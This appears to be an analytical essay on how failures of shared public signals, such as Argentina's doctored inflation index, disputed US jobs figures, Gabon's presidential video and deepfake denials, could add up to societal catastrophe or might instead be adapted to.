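- Bevacqua led a think tank that applied INDEC's old method to prices in the city of Buenos Aires.
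- Some provinces went on publishing their own price indices, although the federal government pressed them to stop or to alter the numbers.
- From 2011, opposition members of Congress published a monthly average of private economists' estimates.

Members of Congress took on this job because they were immune from prosecution. The government had fined some private economists 500,000 pesos each for refusing to hand over their methods, and when a judge rejected the fines, it threatened them with criminal charges. The private figures came from different data and still agreed closely, so anyone who saw two or three of them could tell that the official one was wrong.

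### Who paid for the false figures

Bondholders had the clearest losses. Argentina had about $50 billion of debt whose payments rose with the official index. In a comment published with Cavallo and colleagues' paper, the economist Stefan Nagel calculated that understating inflation by 10 percentage points saved the government about $5 billion a year in principal alone. If an investor holds a ten-year indexed bond for 100 pesos while prices rise by 20% a year and the official index rises by 10%, she receives 259 pesos at the end instead of 619, losing 58% of her money's purchasing power.

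Investors soon worked this out. The "real" yield on these bonds, meaning the return on top of official inflation, rose from about 5% in 2007 to nearly 15% in 2008, as if buyers had added back the 10 points missing from the official figure. New borrowing became more expensive, and in 2008 Argentina paid Venezuela 15% interest on newly issued debt. The government's own pension funds held most of the inflation-linked bonds, which meant that much of what it saved came out of public pensions.

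Argentines couldn't link rents and wages to inflation or set them in a foreign currency, so both sides had to guess future inflation each time they signed a contract. Bank deposits fell and capital left the country, and in 2011 the government imposed exchange controls. False statistics probably contributed to the capital flight, though high inflation alone gave savers enough reason to move their money.

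### What households made of the official rate

Torcuato Di Tella University began asking households about inflation in August 2006, a few months before Argentina's government took over the consumer price index. The median household forecast soon diverged from the official rate and followed private estimates instead. This shows that people didn't take the official figures at face value, but not whether they ignored them or adjusted for their bias.

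Cavallo and colleagues ran an online survey experiment with 3,138 adults in December 2012. A control group received no information. The others read one sentence stating that annual inflation was about 10%, 20% or 30%, according to either an official or an unofficial source. Each message was based on a real published figure. For example, the official 10% came from the consumer price index, and the official 30% came from wage growth, which local economists used as a rough guide to inflation. Respondents then gave their own estimate of inflation over the past year.

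The control group's average answer was 28.3%. The other groups answered as follows.

| Inflation rate in the message | Average answer if the source was official | Average answer if the source was unofficial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.6% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 34.8% |

An official figure of 10% led respondents to almost the same answer as an unofficial 20%, and an official 20% led to nearly the same answer as an unofficial 30%. Respondents seem to have treated official figures as about 10 points too low. They would have given the same answer to all three official messages if they had ignored the figures, and the same answer to both sources if they had taken the figures at face value.

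The researchers explain this with a model in which a person's new estimate of inflation is a weighted average:

new estimate = w₀ × earlier belief + w₁ × private figure + w₂ × (official figure − suspected bias).

The weights add up to 1, and a source gets more weight if the person thinks it is more precise. Suppose a shopkeeper believes that inflation is 25%, then sees a private figure of 24% and an official one of 10%. She suspects that the official figure is biased down by 10 points, so she reads it as 20%. With a weight of 0.4 on her earlier belief and 0.3 on each figure, her new estimate is 23.2%. She also becomes more suspicious of the government, since the official figure is 14 points below the private one and she had allowed for only 10. In the model, people detect a bias more slowly when private figures are less precise, which may help explain why a government would threaten the economists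 who produce them.

In a second published comment, Ricardo Reis pointed out that people asked for a number tend to give one closer to any number they have just heard. Earlier work by the same three researchers had found that only about half of the reaction to such messages was genuine. But this tendency can't explain why people answered differently when the same number came from a different source. Reis also noted that the results don't prove that people added a constant 10 points, since they might have raised the official figure by some percentage.

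Nagel objected that the experiment relied on a misunderstanding. Respondents had to assume that an official 30% referred to consumer prices, and some may have guessed that it didn't. The sample was also unrepresentative. About 61% had completed higher education, compared with 16% of the population, and only 24% had voted for President Cristina Kirchner in 2011, compared with 54% nationally. The results were similar after the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the population.

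### Did private corrections restore a common measure?

Suppose a landlord and a tenant both know that the official inflation rate of 10% is too low. The landlord adds 12 points and the tenant adds 8. Both corrections are reasonable, and their average may be exactly right, but on a rent of 10,000 pesos their figures differ by 400 pesos. A figure they both accepted would have prevented this dispute. If people's corrections vary around the truth with a standard deviation of 3 points, the errors cancel out in the national average, but two people chosen at random will still differ by 3.4 points on average.

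The published discussion of the study supports this concern. Nagel argued that even a constant bias makes people less certain about inflation, and cited a finding that price dispersion, the spread in what sellers charge, grew by 13% after the manipulation began. Another participant cautioned that inflation was rising at the same time, which also increases dispersion. Reis thought Argentines must have been quite unsure of the inflation rate, because a single sentence in a survey could move their answers so far. Justin Wolfers added that a sensible average can hide many wild individual beliefs.

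People's own shopping experience was a poor replacement for the index as a guide to inflation. In 2013 the government extended its price controls, and Cavallo and colleagues questioned customers leaving supermarkets in Buenos Aires. Store records showed that controlled products had risen by 1.9% over the year and other products by 21.7%, but customers remembered no difference between the two groups. They also remembered far larger increases than had occurred. More than 40% of their answers implied that a price had changed by over 60%, but fewer than 5% of prices had changed that much.

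The private indices did better, because anyone could look them up and expect others to have seen them. The congressional average may have come closest to a new shared signal, since a single group published one figure every month. But it had no legal force, and the government kept paying bondholders based on the official index.

The years of manipulation also seem to have made people slow to believe that inflation was falling. PriceStats' measure of inflation fell from 25.8% in January 2013 to 17.7% in May, while households went on expecting about 30%. They may have thought the price controls wouldn't last, but respondents in the experiment also reacted about twice as strongly to news of higher inflation as to news of lower inflation, even from unofficial sources. Cavallo and colleagues suggest that people who had learned to expect understatement discounted any low figure, even an accurate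 one from a private source. If so, their doubt could have helped keep inflation high, because workers who expect 30% inflation will ask for raises to match.

In Ecuador, by contrast, a software bug rather than tampering made the inflation figures wrong for several months. A study cited by Nagel found that the error substantially changed people's expectations. An honest office that makes a mistake can therefore mislead the public more than a dishonest one whose figures people have learned to correct for.

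### Rebuilding the index

Argentina's government first tried to repair the index without a change of leadership. In January 2014, a year after the International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured the country for its poor data, INDEC launched a new consumer price index. It matched private estimates at first but drifted away from them again within months, so anyone who had stopped correcting the official figure would soon have been wrong about inflation again.

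Mauricio Macri, an opposition politician, became president in December 2015. His new head of INDEC, Jorge Todesca, compared the institute to "scorched earth" and suspended the index. Bevacqua returned as technical director and said a new index would take eight months, but the government dismissed her again in February 2016. INDEC resumed publication that June, and the IMF lifted its censure in November.

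For half a year, the country had no official national inflation rate. This was inconvenient for anyone negotiating a wage, but another doubtful number would have kept people guessing about the true rate. According to Cavallo, the government never corrected the old figures for investors who had already lost money.

### The dispute over US employment figures

On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported weak job growth for July and lowered its estimates for May and June by 258,000 jobs. Such revisions are routine, because the first estimate comes out before all employers have replied. President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and called the figures "rigged". Bloom, Groshen and colleagues write in *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (2026) that his administration has never presented evidence for that claim.

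Argentina's government removed a statistician and then falsified the numbers. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reports no evidence of manipulation in the United States, and the BLS has continued to publish unwelcome figures, including job losses in some months and a jump in inflation during the war with Iran. So far, the risk there is that people will doubt honest figures.

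Bloom and colleagues tried to estimate the economic cost of that doubt, using an index that counts newspaper articles about uncertainty over economic policy. The index rose by 50% in the week after the dismissal of the BLS commissioner, partly because of the job revisions and other news, including a resignation at the Federal Reserve on the same day. Using their preferred method, they attribute a 9% rise to the dismissal; a looser method gives 33%. Based on research into how uncertainty affects the economy, they estimate the lost output at roughly $20 billion, compared with an annual BLS budget of $704 million.

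The estimate is rough. It relies on a count of newspaper articles, which a widely reported dismissal will raise whether or not any company changes its plans, and the $20 billion figure depends on assumptions about how long the uncertainty lasted. One of the researchers, Erica Groshen, is a former BLS commissioner. Even so, a loss one-tenth as large would exceed the bureau's budget.

Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative critic of the BLS, to replace McEntarfer, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had joined the bureau in 2015. Hours earlier, the BLS had published its largest downward revisions since those before McEntarfer's dismissal.

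Matsumoto took over a weaker organisation. Mutikani reports that more than a third of its senior positions were vacant at the start of 2026. Because it lacked resources, the BLS had cut the sample of prices behind its consumer price index and ended about 350 producer price indices. During a 43-day government shutdown in 2025, its staff couldn't survey households, so October 2025 has no unemployment rate, the first such gap in the agency's history. These problems came more from shortages of money and staff than from any attempt to change a result. But a smaller sample usually makes estimates noisier, and people who have heard the figures called "rigged" may take an ordinary error as proof.

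Polls show that trust in federal information has fallen. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) asked about several kinds of information, and the polling firm SSRS (2026) asked about federal statistics in general. Revolving Door Project (2026), an advocacy group, quotes a third series from the American Statistical Association.

| Poll | What people expressed | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
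| AP-NORC | High trust in federal information on jobs | 25% (2024) | 15% (summer 2026) |
| AP-NORC | High trust in federal information on inflation and living costs | 26% (2024) | 18% (summer 2026) |
| SSRS | A tendency to trust federal statistics | 53% (June 2025) | 47% (March 2026) |
| American Statistical Association | Trust in federal statistics | 57% (June 2025) | 50% (February 2026) |

The dismissal can't explain all of this, because trust in federal information about health care and the environment fell by about as much in AP-NORC's poll. People may have lost faith in the government generally. SSRS found no significant change in the share who consider federal statistics accurate (42%), so some Americans may have become warier of the people in charge without deciding that the numbers are wrong.

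Disagreement about how to correct official figures may matter more for coordination than the average level of trust in them. In early 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 62% of Democrats but only 26% of Republicans thought the government understated unemployment. For inflation, the shares were 59% and 28%. Fortune (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans swap positions on whether to trust government information when the presidency changes party. Partisan disagreement about the figures predates the dismissal. In the 2016 discussion of the Argentine study, Wolfers said that 53% of Republicans believed unemployment had risen under President Obama, although the official rate had fallen from 7.8% to 4.9%.

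Argentines could at least see several private estimates that agreed the official inflation rate was about 10 points too low. If American managers accept an official rate of 3% while their employees assume the real rate is 5%, the two sides will start wage talks 2 points apart, with no obvious way to settle who is right.

Political interference, not AI, caused the trouble in both countries. But AI programs that pose as survey respondents could one day distort official figures without any politician's involvement. A government that disliked a figure could also blame it on such programs, even if they had played no part.

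### A president's video in Gabon

People may disbelieve a leader's statement because they think the leader is lying or the recording is fake. Both suspicions arose in Gabon, in central Africa, after President Ali Bongo had a stroke in October 2018 and stayed abroad for treatment. The government released so little information that some people thought he was dead. On 31 December it broadcast a short New Year's address that Bongo had given in Morocco.

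The address made matters worse. Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019) reports that viewers found it odd how little Bongo's face moved and how rarely he blinked (about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the usual rate). Bruno Ben Moubamba, a politician who had run against him twice, called the video a deepfake. On 7 January, soldiers seized the national radio station and announced that they were taking power.

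The soldiers appear to have believed that the video of Bongo was real, so their words don't support the claim that suspicion of a deepfake nearly brought down the government. In their statement, which Financial Afrik (2019) published in full, they never called the footage fake. Their leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, said that the address had strengthened doubts about Bongo's ability to do his job. He accused the regime of putting on show a sick man who had lost several of his physical and mental faculties, a complaint that makes sense only if the man in the video was Bongo.

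The footage of Bongo was probably genuine. In two early assessments for Mother Jones, neither of them definitive, digital forensics specialist Hany Farid thought something looked wrong, while the detection firm Deeptrace Labs did not believe it was a deepfake. Later forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation, according to MIT Technology Review. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes Bongo's appearance to make-up, poor health and cosmetic surgery. Marc Ona Essangui, a Gabonese activist who accused the government of hiding the president's condition, also thought the video showed the real Bongo after a stroke.

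A genuine video can still carry a misleading message. Bongo said he was recovering, but viewers who saw a man too ill to govern had reason to doubt him without suspecting a deepfake. The soldiers had other grievances, including killings in August 2016 for which they blamed the regime. DW's *Gabon foils army coup attempt* (2019) describes rising unemployment, repeated strikes and a family that had ruled for half a century. African Arguments' *Gabon’s coup may be over, but its many crises are not* adds that the country had a power vacuum, with the president away for more than two months. The suspicion of a deepfake may have increased public distrust, but there is no good evidence that it caused the coup attempt.

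The attempt also failed to coordinate soldiers and civilians. Obiang told people over the radio to wake their neighbours and occupy airports and public buildings, and told soldiers to find weapons. Everyone listening learned the plan at the same moment, but a soldier in his barracks still had to guess whether the rest of the army would join a lieutenant from a movement that, according to the Egmont Institute, nobody had heard of before. Loyal forces retook the station within about four hours and later found Obiang hiding under a bed.

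The government had left itself no easy way to prove that Bongo could govern. After two months of secrecy, people had little reason to trust a short, edited recording from the same officials. A live appearance before independent journalists would have been harder to dismiss, though it might have confirmed how ill he was.

### Does it pay to call real evidence fake?

In Gabon, a president's opponents said that a genuine video of him was fake. Leaders can also dismiss genuine evidence against themselves as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Farid told Mother Jones that about half a dozen politicians from developing countries had asked him to examine videos that seemed to show them in compromising sexual situations. Some may well have been victims of forgery. But a politician whose video was genuine could make the same request, and voters would have to wait for an expert to determine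 whether it was real.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2023) tested whether false denials help politicians facing real scandals. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about such scandals, mostly from written reports and sometimes from video. Some then saw an invented response in which the politician either claimed that the story was misinformation and that it was hard to know what to believe, or accused opponents of spreading misinformation. Comparison groups saw an apology or no response.

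Both kinds of false denial raised support for politicians more than silence or an apology when the scandal was reported in text, but were largely ineffective when it was shown on video. EGAP's *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, a summary of the research, notes that the denials worked even on voters from other parties. In the same research, a fact-check could eliminate the gain in support, and the denials didn't reduce general trust in the media.

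Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) call the result for video inconclusive. Politicians who stressed uncertainty did no better than those who stayed silent, but there were some signs that blaming opponents helped even when participants had watched the footage. The video experiments also did not include an apology for comparison. Grohmann and colleagues question the original conclusion's assumption that people readily believe what they see.

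That assumption has probably become weaker. The experiments were done before the preprint appeared in 2023, when fewer people had seen a convincing AI video. Diel and colleagues found that people are poor at telling fake videos from real ones, and viewers who know they are easily fooled have more reason to accept a denial. The text results may therefore now predict how people respond to video better than the video results do.

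Even a denial that persuades few people could protect a politician, though these experiments did not test this, because they measured what participants thought of the politician and not what they expected others to think. Suppose a party can remove its leader only if 30 of its 50 legislators vote against him, and those who vote against him will lose their posts if the vote fails. A recording of him taking a bribe leaks, and all 50 believe it. He calls it AI-generated on the evening news. None of them believes him, but each now wonders whether the others do, or whether they will use the denial as an excuse to wait. If enough of them hold back for that reason, he keeps his job.

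## How could failures of shared signals add up to a catastrophe?

Several writers argue that failures of shared signals could add up to a catastrophe. Few people would use that word for a single harmful failure, such as a corrupt leader keeping his job because his legislators can't count on each other, a misdirected evacuation alert, a false headline about tariffs or nine years of doctored inflation figures. The writers disagree about how a catastrophe would happen, and some mean the end of a democracy while others mean the end of civilisation.

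### Why confusion hurts democracies

In *Information Attacks on Democracies* (2018), political scientist Henry Farrell and computer security expert Bruce Schneier try to explain why the same disinformation campaigns that stabilize the government in Russia destabilize the United States. They treat a whole political system as an information system that an attacker can probe for weak points.

They divide what people know about politics into two kinds. Common political knowledge is what people broadly agree on, such as who the rulers are and how elections work. Contested political knowledge covers matters on which people disagree, such as how high taxes should be. (Common political knowledge is looser than common knowledge in game theory, since it requires only broad agreement.) Democracies and autocracies need different mixtures of the two:

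| | Stable democracy | Stable autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who will hold power in the long run | Contested | Common |
| Who the other political groups are, and how much support they have | Common | Contested |
| Whether elections work and are fair | Common | Need not be common |

A democracy benefits from uncertainty about who will win the next election, because rival parties have to compete by offering better proposals. But this works only if voters agree on the rules and know what the parties stand for. An autocracy needs everyone to know who is in charge, and it is safer if its opponents don't know how numerous they are. Before the Arab Spring, Tunisia's government required citizens to support it in public, so people who detested it couldn't see how many others felt the same way. Facebook let them find out, and when an incident sparked a protest, they quickly organised mass demonstrations.

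Confusion helps autocrats and harms democracies. If people begin to dispute who won an election or whether a census is accurate, they lose shared knowledge they need to argue productively about everything else. An attacker can cause this confusion without convincing anyone of a particular lie. In *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* (2018), Farrell and Schneier describe how an attacker can "flood" public debate until citizens no longer know which groups are real or who might ally with whom.

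Farrell and Schneier want governments to take such attacks by insiders as seriously as those from abroad. On that view, a president who calls jobs figures "rigged" without evidence can do the same damage as a foreign campaign with the same message. Defenders can also do harm by accident because, as Farrell and Schneier warn in *Defending Democratic Mechanisms and Institutions against Disinformation Attacks*, efforts to protect a system also affect what the public believes about it. For example, officials who announce that they have fixed a flaw in voting machines may make voters more suspicious, even if the fix makes the count safer.

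In the same essay they call their account "necessarily limited". It relies on examples and doesn't measure how much confusion a democracy can absorb. It is also a theory about who stays in power, not about whether a country can contain an epidemic. Autocrats whose citizens distrust official figures and each other may stay in power and still respond terribly to an outbreak.

### From damaged politics to an existential threat

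Herbert Lin, a Stanford cybersecurity researcher, argued that corrupted information makes nuclear war and climate change more dangerous, and that information warfare carried out with computers has itself become an existential threat (Lin 2019). He feared a "global information dystopia" in which people abandon logic, truth and reality as the basis of self-government.

It is easy to accept that bad information worsens other dangers. The claim that it could end civilisation without a war or climate change needs further argument, because people have recovered from long periods of bad information before. Eastern Europeans lived with state-controlled news for four decades and then built democracies. By 2021 Lin was describing a narrower danger, at least before Congress, calling information warfare an existential threat to US society and democracy (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Congressional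 testimony*, 2021). A country can lose its democracy without civilisation ending, so evidence for the narrower claim doesn't establish the broader one.

Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, made a more careful case using the idea of "epistemic security", meaning a society's ability to protect the processes through which people produce, distribute and judge reliable information. With Britain's defence laboratory, they ran workshops on six invented crises. According to *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, from CSER, the Cambridge research centre where some of the team worked, these included a global epidemic, an economic collapse, and "epistemic babble", in which the public can no longer tell truth from fiction. Several problems recurred across the scenarios. Attackers could spread falsehoods easily, people had too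 little attention for the messages that mattered, and closed groups rejected anything that challenged them. The team concluded that people are less likely to act together if they don't share a belief about what the crisis is or whether the proposed response will work.

One of the team said in The Star's *The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (2022) that even if it were clear how to save the world, an untrustworthy information system could prevent it. On this account, something else creates the threat, and the loss of shared signals stops societies from averting it.

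Seger's *Exploring epistemic security* gives an example of each way a signal can fail. In an imagined case, a text message warns of a likely nuclear strike on the nearest city, and the recipient's first thought is that it may well be fake. In a real case in London in 2017, two men shouted at each other on an underground platform at Oxford Circus, false reports of gunshots spread on Twitter, and a crowd of Christmas shoppers stampeded.

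Demos, a British think tank, repeated the exercise in September 2025 with 30 experts and four new scenarios, and published the results as *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (2026). In *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (2026), Seger explains one of them, a collapse of the British banking system, step by step:

1. A hostile state spends months spreading exaggerated but plausible stories about the banks.
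2. Small but real thefts from accounts come to light, and the attackers present them as proof of a cover-up.
3. Deepfakes of trusted financial figures tell people to act, and panic spreads through messaging apps.
4. Banking apps buckle under the surge of transfers, which looks like further proof.
5. One bank needs emergency help from the Treasury, and the public takes this as confirmation that the system is failing.

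Most of these steps have some precedent. In 2019, rumours on WhatsApp, helped by a real fall in Metro Bank's share price, led customers to withdraw money from the bank. But Metro Bank stayed solvent and the trouble went no further. Steps that have each happened separately may never happen in a row. Seger writes that if the scenario hasn't come true, this is only because the right factors have not yet aligned, but the same could be said of almost any disaster that hasn't happened. Seger also says that earlier exercises anticipated communication failures during COVID-19 and events like the 2024 riots in Southport, England. This is mildly encouraging for the method, though broad scenarios are likely to resemble some real event eventually.

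### Many small harms and one shock

Seger's bank scenario unfolds quickly, but the groundwork takes months. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes slow build-ups to catastrophe more generally in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The paper contrasts decisive risk, in which one extremely powerful AI system causes a sudden disaster, with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until a shock breaks it. Greenhouse gases work in a similar way, since no single emission matters much, but together emissions can permanently change the climate.

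She illustrates the idea with an imagined "perfect storm" in 2040. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the world economy has split into rival blocs, governments watch their citizens constantly, and hackers break into household devices. Shared ways of checking facts have also decayed. People can't tell synthetic records from authentic ones, so official sources have lost their authority. Fake messages from friends and relatives make private communication unreliable too.

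Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the markets, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order, and governments are too busy with their own emergencies to respond together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Simultaneous attacks on the power grids of three continents start this disaster, and damaged verification is one of several things that make the repair harder. Such attacks would be terrible even for people who trusted each other completely, so we can't tell from the story how much difference the loss of shared signals makes.

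Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how fast COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That explains how damage spreads, but not why it would be permanent. Help can spread through the same connections, and the world survived COVID-19. She acknowledges that nobody has yet tested models of these interacting harms against historical data, and she doesn't say where the breaking points are. Her evidence comes mainly from other systems where small failures have spread, such as power grids and financial markets.

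*The AI Risk Spectrum* applies the same idea to information and traces the damage to ordinary business decisions. A newspaper short of money uses AI to write articles. A platform's filters reward posts that look trustworthy, whether or not they are. Researchers use AI to publish faster, and some papers end up citing each other's invented references. Each choice makes sense to the person who makes it. People could still check what they read, but checking takes more effort than most are willing to make, and many eventually give up trying to find out what is true. The paper calls this "epistemic learned helplessness".

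The paper is more cautious in classifying the result than in describing it. It lists a fractured shared reality that makes collective decisions impossible as a catastrophic risk, meaning one that affects roughly a tenth of humanity or more but allows eventual recovery. It reserves "existential" for losses from which humanity could never recover, and cites an argument that irrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely.

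On the most sweeping view, the failure also reinforces itself. As AI-written claims pile up faster than anyone can check them, people stop asking what is true and go along with whatever they expect others to accept. Flooding people with claims then becomes a more useful way to block a decision, so more claims appear and checking becomes harder still. The failure spreads from neighbours to courts and regulators, then to national governments, and finally to treaties, because a government whose citizens can't agree that a threat exists can't credibly promise other governments to act on it. Humanity would then have no means of dealing with any large danger, including dangerous AI.

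People who take this view tend to offer it as a hypothesis and accept that each step could fail. The view seems to assume that a society has to check most of what it hears, when people need to check only the few messages they act on together. A control room that receives 350 more reports a day than it can check is in trouble, but a town with 350 unchecked rumours may be fine if everybody trusts its one siren.

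### Causing a disaster or making one worse

A false shared signal can cause a disaster directly when people act on it and their actions do the damage, as in the Oxford Circus stampede. It can also worsen a disaster that has another cause. Sienicki and Sienicki focus mainly on this second role of information disorder, describing how distrust of emergency messages can obstruct the response to an epidemic, a military crisis or an infrastructure failure. They therefore recommend studying how much information disorder impairs coordination, not just how much synthetic content there is.

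A disruption can also prolong itself. If a power cut brings down the phone network, repair crews can't organise, so the power stays off for longer. Safeguards that look separate may also fail together because they depend on the same thing. A city could lose its alert system, hospital hotline and police radio network at once if all three share one data centre.

War is the most worrying catastrophe that a false signal could cause directly. Sienicki and Sienicki note that armed forces can mistake an error for a deliberate act, and that automation may leave them less time to check. A forged report of a missile launch might then start a war that nobody had planned. But governments don't rely on the signals the public sees, and during Hawaii's false alert the military soon knew that there was no missile. A forger would have to deceive military sensors and closed communication lines, so the risk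 depends more on the security of those systems than on public trust.

Most of the threat model therefore depends on failures of shared signals making other disasters worse. This makes the threat more plausible, since it requires only that people hesitate at a bad moment, but it also means that the size of the danger depends on how often such moments occur.

### What the chain would need

For failures of shared signals to end in permanent catastrophe by this route, five things have to happen.

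1. **Several signals fail together.** If only one fails, people can usually turn to another. Signals with a common source can fail together, as Hawaii's phones, televisions and radios did, and Americans have lost trust in several kinds of federal information at once. But even in the worst cases so far, something independent kept working. Argentines had private price indices, and Hawaii's sirens stayed silent. There is no well-documented case in which AI discredited a country's alerts, statistics and official statements all at once.

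2. **The substitutes fail too.** Kasirzadeh's point about private messages matters here, because people who distrust the government often ask a relative. A long power failure would also cut off most ways of asking. Yet some substitutes don't depend on any technology that AI can imitate, such as knocking on doors, as neighbours did in Paradise. These methods work for a street or a small town. It is much less clear what could replace a national signal within a few days.

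3. **A crisis arrives that requires joint action.** Crises are certain to come, and they attract false reports. Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, describes a warning from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, that people increasingly use AI to spread disinformation after terrorist attacks and similar events. Silence can do harm as well. Seger blames slow official information for leaving a gap that invented stories about the Southport attacker filled before the riots. However, some emergencies, such as tornadoes, need little coordination.

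4. **Trust does not return in time.** How long is too long depends on the crisis. The 24 minutes that traders waited for a denial of the false tariff headline would be very fast for a health ministry. Argentina went more than nine years without an official inflation rate that people could take at face value. Trust can also return without restoring coordination, since the agencies in the earlier alert example might each go on waiting for the other. What nobody has measured is how quickly people start relying on a signal again after a campaign of deliberate forgery.

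5. **The damage cannot be undone.** This has the least support. Every documented failure of a shared signal has left behind a society that could recover, even where people died or lost their savings. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that a permanent outcome needs its own explanation, because a disaster on the scale of a whole civilisation could still leave survivors able to rebuild.

The probability of the whole chain depends heavily on whether the conditions are linked. If each had a one-in-five chance and they were independent, all five would occur together once in 3,125 cases. If the first had a one-in-five chance but then raised the chance of each of the others to one in two, all five would occur together once in 80 cases. These probabilities are invented, but they show why shared weaknesses matter so much. A forger who strikes during a crisis, when people are frightened and officials are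 busy, makes several of the conditions more likely at once.

### An illustration: an epidemic and a forged order

The following scenario is an illustration, not a forecast. A new virus reaches a region of five million people. There are 500 new infections a day, and the number doubles every four days until people act together, after which it halves every eight days. The hospitals can cope with up to 8,000 new infections a day. No group can do much to slow the virus alone. Employers have to send staff home, supermarkets have to deliver food, the police have to keep the delivery routes open, and a neighbouring region has to lend nurses.

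| Day | What happens | New infections a day | What could break the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A forged recording of the health minister tells people to leave the city before the roads close, and thousands go | 600 | The ministry sends a denial to every phone within the hour |
| 2 | The ministry orders people to stay at home. Many take the order for another fake | 700 | People know one place where they can check any order |
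| 4 | The supermarkets believe the order but doubt that the police will open the routes, and the police wait for the supermarkets | 1,000 | Officials hold a roll call on a closed line, so that each hears the others commit |
| 8 | Forged case figures suggest that the outbreak is fading, and some employers reopen | 2,000 | Doctors describe what they see on their wards |
| 12 | The neighbouring region trusts none of the figures and keeps its nurses | 4,000 | The neighbours test travellers themselves |
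| 16 | The hospitals reach their limit | 8,000 | Visible illness persuades people whom no official could |
| 20 | Everyone finally acts together | 16,000 | |

People believe false signals on days 1 and 8, and doubt true ones on days 2, 4 and 12. If everyone had followed the genuine order on day 2, infections would have peaked at about 700 a day. The doubt created by the forger delays their response by 18 days, which makes the peak about 23 times higher. Hospitals are over capacity for 12 days, and patients die whom doctors could have saved.

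A catastrophe also requires that nothing interrupt this chain of events. If joint action began as late as day 12, infections would peak at 4,000 a day, half of what the hospitals can handle. The table may also overstate the danger, because it assumes that people do nothing until they all act together. People whose neighbours are falling ill can decide to avoid crowds without official advice. If such caution lengthened the doubling time from four days to eight, starting on day 8, there would be about 5,700 new infections on day 20, and the hospitals would never reach their limit.

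That protection depends on the disease. If people spread a virus for two weeks before they feel ill, they have to rely on test results and official figures to learn of the danger in time. Forged and doubted signals would therefore be far more dangerous with such a virus than with one that makes people ill the next day.

Every step can happen without AI. People can forge an order or invent case figures themselves, and false claims about cures and masks spread widely during COVID-19. But AI lets a forger respond to events more quickly. Someone could have a convincing new recording ready within minutes of every real announcement.

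### Temporary disaster and permanent loss

Even in the worst case, the epidemic ends. The region has suffered a disaster that better signals might have prevented, but its people still have their schools, farms and power stations, and its neighbours can send help once they believe the figures. The loss would be permanent only if something similar happened almost everywhere at once and the survivors could not rebuild.

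Sienicki and Sienicki count three outcomes as permanent loss: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a state in which humans have lost all real influence over their future for good. They stress that a society which hasn't recovered by some date may still recover later. In simplified form, their accounting is

chance of permanent loss = p × (1 − Q) + d,

where p is the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, Q is the chance that humanity avoids permanent loss if one happens, and d is the chance of permanent loss without such a catastrophe.

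Suppose that p is 5% over some period, Q is 99%, and d is zero. The chance of permanent loss is then 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Now suppose that unreliable signals let more emergencies grow into catastrophes, which raises p to 8%, and make recovery slightly harder, which lowers Q to 98%. The chance more than triples to 0.16%, or one in 625, even if no false signal started any of the catastrophes. These numbers are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate any of the quantities.

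Real cases provide evidence almost entirely about p. Alerts, bank runs and doubtful statistics show how a society can fail to contain trouble early. They provide very little evidence about Q, because none of them came close to destroying a society's ability to recover.

Lin's information dystopia belongs under d if it would last forever. It might come about without any single disaster. A society that could no longer settle facts might hand more and more decisions to automated systems, simply because their rules would be the same for everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating decisions isn't a permanent loss as long as people have a realistic way to take them back. Voters who had let software set the national budget could still elect a government that promised to switch it off, if they trusted the vote count.

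## Why might societies adapt instead?

When Argentina's official inflation rate became unreliable, people turned to private estimates. Sceptics of the catastrophe argument expect something similar with AI. They think people will learn which messages to ignore, find better ways to check the rest, and go on acting together.

### Faked recordings are not new

Habgood-Coote (2023) points out in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* that photographers have altered their pictures since the 1840s. Many early outdoor scenes combined one negative of the land with another of the sky. After the fall of the Paris Commune in 1871, Eugène Appert sold pictures of its atrocities that he had made by photographing actors and replacing their heads with those of the rebels. In 1898, film-makers used toy boats to stage naval battles from the Spanish-American War.

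In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs that appeared to show ghosts, the New York World asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Yet readers later came to trust newspaper photographs. In the 1880s, journalists commonly invented details to liven up a story. By the late 1890s, they saw themselves as a profession committed to facts, and "faker" had become an insult. Press photographers went through the same change somewhat later.

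Habgood-Coote concludes that social norms, not the camera alone, made photographs trustworthy. A press photographer who fakes a picture risks losing work and reputation. If such norms are why people can rely on recordings, easier forgery need not end their trust, as long as newsrooms keep punishing forgers.

In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, the philosopher Regina Rini (2020) describes recordings as a check on what people say, a special role that she thinks this history misses. President Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until a tape of his own voice proved otherwise. Such cases are rare, but anyone who might be on tape has a reason to tell the truth. That reason weakens if a liar can dismiss any tape as fake. Rini fears that a few highly public disputes over recordings would be enough for everyone to learn that tapes can be dismissed this way.

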